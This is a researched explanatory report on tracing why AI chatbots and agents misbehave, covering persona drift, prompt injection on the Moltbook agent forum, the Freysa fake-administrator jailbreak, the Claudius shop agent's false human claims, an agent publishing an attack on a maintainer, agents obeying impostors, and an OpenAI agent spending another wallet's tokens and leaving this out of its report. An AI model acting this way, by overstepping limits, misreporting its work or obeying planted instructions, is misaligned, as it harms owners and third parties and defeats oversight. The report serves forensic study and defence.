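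On the evening at the beach, Small asked ChatGPT what had happened. It dropped Solara's voice, apologised in the generic tone of a new conversation and told her the meeting was never going to be real. Solara soon returned and said the soulmate wasn't ready. A blunt question about a failed prediction may have brought back the default assistant for a reply or two, much as practical interruptions did in the drift experiments. Solara's quick return suggests that the material sustaining the persona was still in the context. To identify that material, an investigator would look at what Small wrote between the apology and Solara's return.

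Small shared transcripts with NPR, and its story, which OPB carried, quotes them on the meetings. For the chatbot's first claim, about the lifetimes, the story relies on her recollection. The most decisive record would therefore be the writing session in which that claim first appeared, including her drafts, the chatbot's memory at the time and the model version. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a faithful replay would probably need OpenAI's help.

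In both Small's case and that of Gavalas, chatbots from two different companies also sent people to real places to meet someone, or collect something, that was never there. The cases of James and Gavalas both involve a story about a trapped AI that needs a new home. No single company's system prompt could account for these shared plots. Stories about captive machines and destined lovers are common in the text that every large model learns from, and this may be enough to explain the similarities, though the cases that make the news are also the ones with the most striking plots.

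### Whether anyone looked for planted text

The published accounts of these cases do not describe a check for prompt injection. Reporters, lawyers and the companies argue about the user, the model and the design, and assume that no outsider was involved. Yet outside text could have reached the model's context in every case.

| Case | How outside text could have entered | What to check |
|---|---|---|
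| James | Files he pasted in, and any pages ChatGPT read when advising him on what to buy | Passages in the files that neither he nor ChatGPT wrote |
| Gavalas | Web searches, and anything he uploaded | Search results and memory entries from 12 to 15 August |
| Emma | Pages that AI Mode retrieved | Pages loaded before the first advice to conceal |
| Kai | The character's description | Its author, wording and edit history |
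| Small | Drafts, notes or prompts she shared | Text she had copied from elsewhere |

Gavalas's case shows why the check is worth making. The companies and addresses that Gemini gave him were real, and his father's lawyer, Jay Edelson, believes this helped to convince him. Gemini may have reproduced them from its training data, or it may have found them on the web. If it found them on the web, its context during the missions included pages written by outsiders.

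Even so, injection is an unlikely explanation for most of these cases. The money went to computer sellers and to Google, and no outsider is known to have collected anything from Small or the girl in the school case. The stories also lasted for weeks and adapted to each person's life. A planted paragraph could start such a story but would be unlikely to sustain it without much help from the model. Kai is the exception, because a stranger's text may well have been part of his instructions from the first message.

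Google would have had some reason to name an outsider if it had found one, but it spoke of role-play instead. This is weak evidence against prompt injection, since an injection would also have exposed a security flaw in Google's product, and the company may not have looked for one. The chat logs that Joel Gavalas found on his son's computer may not help either, because even a 2,000-page log of messages can leave out every web page the chatbot read.

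## Cases from agents that act on their own

Because an agent's log usually includes its tool calls, an investigator can often see what came before a payment. But an agent may read posts, emails and messages from strangers, and any of them could contain the instruction that led to the payment.

### Wallet addresses on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Many of its members run on OpenClaw, which can prompt an agent every 30 minutes to follow a checklist from Moltbook's server. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could therefore read a stranger's post and act on it while its owner was asleep.

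Blaze Media's *Scammers are now using AI chatbots for financial extortion* (2026) reports that one Moltbook community's description instructed bots to send the cryptocurrency ether to a particular wallet. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a more elaborate attempt, in which an account attracted readers with a post saying that its owner abused it and that it was publishing the owner's wallet key in revenge. The account's other posts contained instructions for building a tool that would transfer cryptocurrency without asking for confirmation. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments.

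These are clear attempts at third-party injection, but there is no documented case of an agent sending money because of one. Zenity Labs did not verify that any attack succeeded. The closest check is in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which found 12,470 different Ethereum addresses in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Of these, 3,529 (28%) had at least one recorded transaction. A small random sample suggested little connection between the transactions and Moltbook, and several transfers happened well before the post that mentioned the address.

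Even a transfer made minutes after a post could be scammers moving their own money through a wallet. The blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, shows when a payment arrived and from which address. To link the payment to the post, the investigator also needs the agent's log, which should show that the agent read the post and then called its payment tool with that address.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes an experiment in which researchers published posts with a harmless link to their own website. In less than a week, agents at more than 1,000 internet addresses had followed it. Opening a link is a much smaller step than sending money. But in preparatory tests, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models mostly ignored posts with simple injection phrases and responded better to stories and open questions. The crude demands for ether may therefore have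 failed where a more carefully written post would work.

### How many "agent" posts people wrote

Moltbook was supposed to be for agents only, but an owner could have an agent post a text word for word. A researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) posed as a bot on the site and apparently went unnoticed. One of the first replies asked the researcher to share a cryptocurrency wallet to win a bet. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, another security company, found they could change live posts on the site. Wiz also counted only about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, according to SecurityWeek.

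Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that posts on a schedule leaves even gaps between posts, while an owner who prompts it now and then leaves uneven ones. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous (CoV below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (CoV above 1) and 29.9% as unclear. The human influence could be anything from writing the text to telling the agent to post something.

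Timing is also only a rough guide to whether a human is involved. Moltbook's checklist suggested posting when an agent had something to share, so an autonomous agent may post at irregular intervals. If it posts at random on one in ten regular visits, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95. A few busy days could push that above 1. An owner who writes every post but schedules them in advance could have a CoV close to 0.

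Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not that the owners wrote the posts. Nobody knows how many Moltbook posts people wrote.

Whether a person or another agent wrote a message matters more for finding the culprit than for explaining a payment, because text from a stranger is third-party injection in either case. The account that posted a wallet address may itself belong to a victim, since other agents republished versions of Zenity Labs' posts. Counting accounts can also mislead, because one person could control many of them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found more than 3,000 malicious posts, with one trading scam coming from two accounts and links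 to cryptocurrency scams coming from 112 accounts, all of which could belong to the same person.

### Freysa and the public log

Freysa, a game released in November 2024, left much less room for doubt. Participants paid to message a bot that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to release it. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them won. The bot transferred 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000, according to The Decoder.

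In the winning message, the participant pretended that the old session had ended and that an administrator was now typing. The participant told the bot that its function for approving transfers was for incoming money, and that it should reply only with a function call, which kept it from writing a refusal. The participant then offered to contribute $100. The bot called the function to accept the contribution and paid out the whole pool.

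A user deliberately steered the agent into making the payment. Willison calls the game a prompt injection challenge, which fits the broader meaning of the term, but no third party was involved. The system prompt and source code were public, and Willison found what appears to be the winning conversation in the site's code, so there is little doubt that the payment wasn't caused by a hidden instruction or an earlier change of character.

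Replays under the public system prompt could show whether the message would have worked every time or the participant was lucky.

Willison gives the final per-message fee as $444.36, while The Decoder reports that fees reached $4,500. The Decoder also reports that 70% of the fees went into the pool. A $47,000 pool would therefore require about $67,000 in fees, or an average of $139 per message, which fits a final fee of $444 much better than one of $4,500.

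### Claudius and the blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius, the Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent in Anthropic's shop experiment, invented a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, an AI safety company that helped run the experiment. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out why Claudius began to role-play as a human.

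Persona drift is the best-supported explanation. The published part of Anthropic's system prompt calls Claudius "a digital agent", so the operator did not tell it to be human. But the prompt also made it the owner of a vending machine, with a name, an email address and a home office, which all suit a human shopkeeper. Some of the setup was also misleading. For example, Claudius was told that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. Employees had been trying to make it misbehave, so one of them could have steered it towards a human identity.

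Anthropic could test these possibilities by restarting from 31 March without the human details, with Slack described correctly, or with employees' messages reworded. Its account describes no such test.

Claudius stopped claiming to be human after it noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never happened, where Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. An investigator with only those notes might have blamed the operator for the whole episode. Investigators therefore need to check an agent's notes about why it did something against its messages, its tool calls and the people it names.

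### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an 1,100-word blog post attacking him. The agent did not ask for money, but the attack, like an unexplained payment, could have come from its owner, its persona file or the model.

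Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), reconstructs the agent's activity from public GitHub records. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in, which is good evidence that software was doing the work. But an owner can order an attack with one short message, and GitHub has no record of what the owner wrote to the agent.

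The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that The Shamblog published, the owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and described giving the agent little supervision beyond short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The owner probably left out a "not", since the surrounding lines are denials, but the statement is the main evidence of what the owner did. It doesn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

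The owner also disclosed the persona file, SOUL.md, in which the agent is a "scientific programming God". The file includes instructions not to back down, to support free speech and not to be an asshole, along with an invitation for the agent to update the file. The owner did not know when the lines about not backing down and free speech were added. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others look like AI writing.

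Rathbun had also spent time on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents there, found that their posts matched their stated personas less and less as they interacted. This makes it more plausible that Rathbun's character changed without an order from its owner, though the study did not measure edits to persona files.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's judgments, and the 75% covers both the case where the owner wrote the file and the case where the agent rewrote it. The owner is more clearly responsible in the first case, but the file probably contributed to the attack in both.

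The copies of SOUL.md that the owner and the agent published mostly match, but this is weak confirmation because the owner controlled the agent's machine and could post on its blog. The session transcripts on that machine could show whether the agent edited the file and whether the owner ordered the attack. Since the owner is also a suspect, the investigator should compare the transcripts with the model providers' logs. The owner had switched between several providers, so no single provider's logs cover everything.

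A replay could then test the model and the file separately. The investigator would send the same rejection to each model the owner had used, with and without the file's combative lines. If the attacks appeared only with those lines, the file contributed to them. If only one model wrote them, its training probably contributed too.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents, which ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could attribute requests more confidently because they made the requests themselves. Each agent had an owner, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, unless a request looked openly suspicious. One gave a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124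 emails, and then the full text of nine.

In one test, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a password secret and later to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it erased its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to set up Ash's mail again. Someone who saw only the missing setup might have suspected a malfunction or persona drift, though a stranger's request had led to it.

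Another researcher changed their Discord name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel they had already been using, Ash detected that the account's user ID had not changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it accepted the name as proof of identity and deleted its memory and persona files on request. A log may therefore show the owner's name on an instruction that someone else sent, so the investigator should check the user ID.

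The hardest case to trace involved a document on GitHub. A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. Ash followed these rules, tried to shut down other agents and shared the document with them. The saved link stayed the same when the document changed, so an investigator would need the version Ash read each time.

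According to the study's companion site (Bau Lab, 2026), the same agent, Ash, resisted other attacks, refusing more than 14 variants of one prompt injection. An agent that refuses an obvious injection may still have followed a subtler one.

*ClawSafety* (2026) takes the study's findings to mean that agents cannot reliably distinguish their owners' instructions from other people's. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures could happen, not to measure how often they do. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) later measured similar failures on fixed tasks. OpenClaw kept the user's trust in 74% of the runs that contained a trap, compared with 94% for another assistant, Fo. Some of OpenClaw's failures came from missing tools rather than poor judgment.

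### An unauthorised payment and an incomplete report

In October 2026, news outlets reported an incident that OpenAI had disclosed, in which an agent spent tokens that did not belong to it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June. The model needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network, and failed to get free ones.

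The model then worked out common recovery phrases, the lists of words that give access to a wallet, to find a wallet with tokens in it. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the model considered the ethics before going ahead. It searched 362 addresses and used a private key to spend from a wallet, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026). The tokens had no market value, but OpenAI classified the spending as unauthorised.

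This could have happened without any planted text or change of character if the task was difficult and the model was willing to cross a boundary. Training likely contributed, since it affects what a model will do to finish a job. OpenAI could replay the task with free tokens available, then with an explicit ban on using other people's wallets. If the model took tokens despite the ban, an unclear instruction would be a poor explanation.

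*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) notes that the model also left the spending out of its report. This could be deliberate concealment or an incomplete summary. Giving the model similar jobs in which it is allowed to spend tokens could help show which. If it reports authorised spending but omits unauthorised spending, concealment becomes more likely. If it omits both, its reports are probably incomplete.

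A harmless memory could also contribute to an unauthorised payment. In *The Memory Trap* (November 2026), agents completed an ordinary task, then carried a transcript or note into a new session with a different task, such as changing a payment. *The Memory Trap* concludes that such memories can lead agents to take irreversible actions without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem. For instance, a note that a user dislikes questions about tidying files might affect how an agent handles money. An investigator who searched the memory only for payment instructions would miss that note.

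### What a chat-only product would have shown

Suppose Mara had been an OpenClaw agent with a wallet and had sent the 200 dollars herself. The table compares the evidence from such a case with the evidence the husband's chat app is likely to provide.

| Question | Agent with a wallet | Chat-only companion |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model read at turn 52? | The session transcript may contain the page's text | The app kept only the page's address |
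| Who was to receive the money? | The payment call identifies the recipient | Mara never named an account |
| Did money move? | The tool's result and the payment record | The husband's bank record, if he paid |
| Who could have influenced the model? | The owner, websites, and strangers or other agents who could message it | The husband, the operator and the authors of any pages or character descriptions |
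| Who holds the main records? | The owner | The operator |

The transcript, unlike the husband's app, could show whether the travel page contained a plea for money. But if Mara also read Moltbook every 30 minutes, the investigator would have to check hundreds of posts. In either case, the person with the best records may also be a suspect. An owner could alter the transcript, and an operator could withhold the system prompt.

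A chat-only product has the advantage that a person must read the request before any money can move. The husband read Mara's request, so he can describe what he understood and which part persuaded him. An agent can pay without anyone watching, and its later explanation may be as unreliable as Claudius's notes.

Better logs can show that an instruction came from a web page or from an account using the owner's name. They help less with persona drift, which may involve no such instruction, as in Claudius's case.
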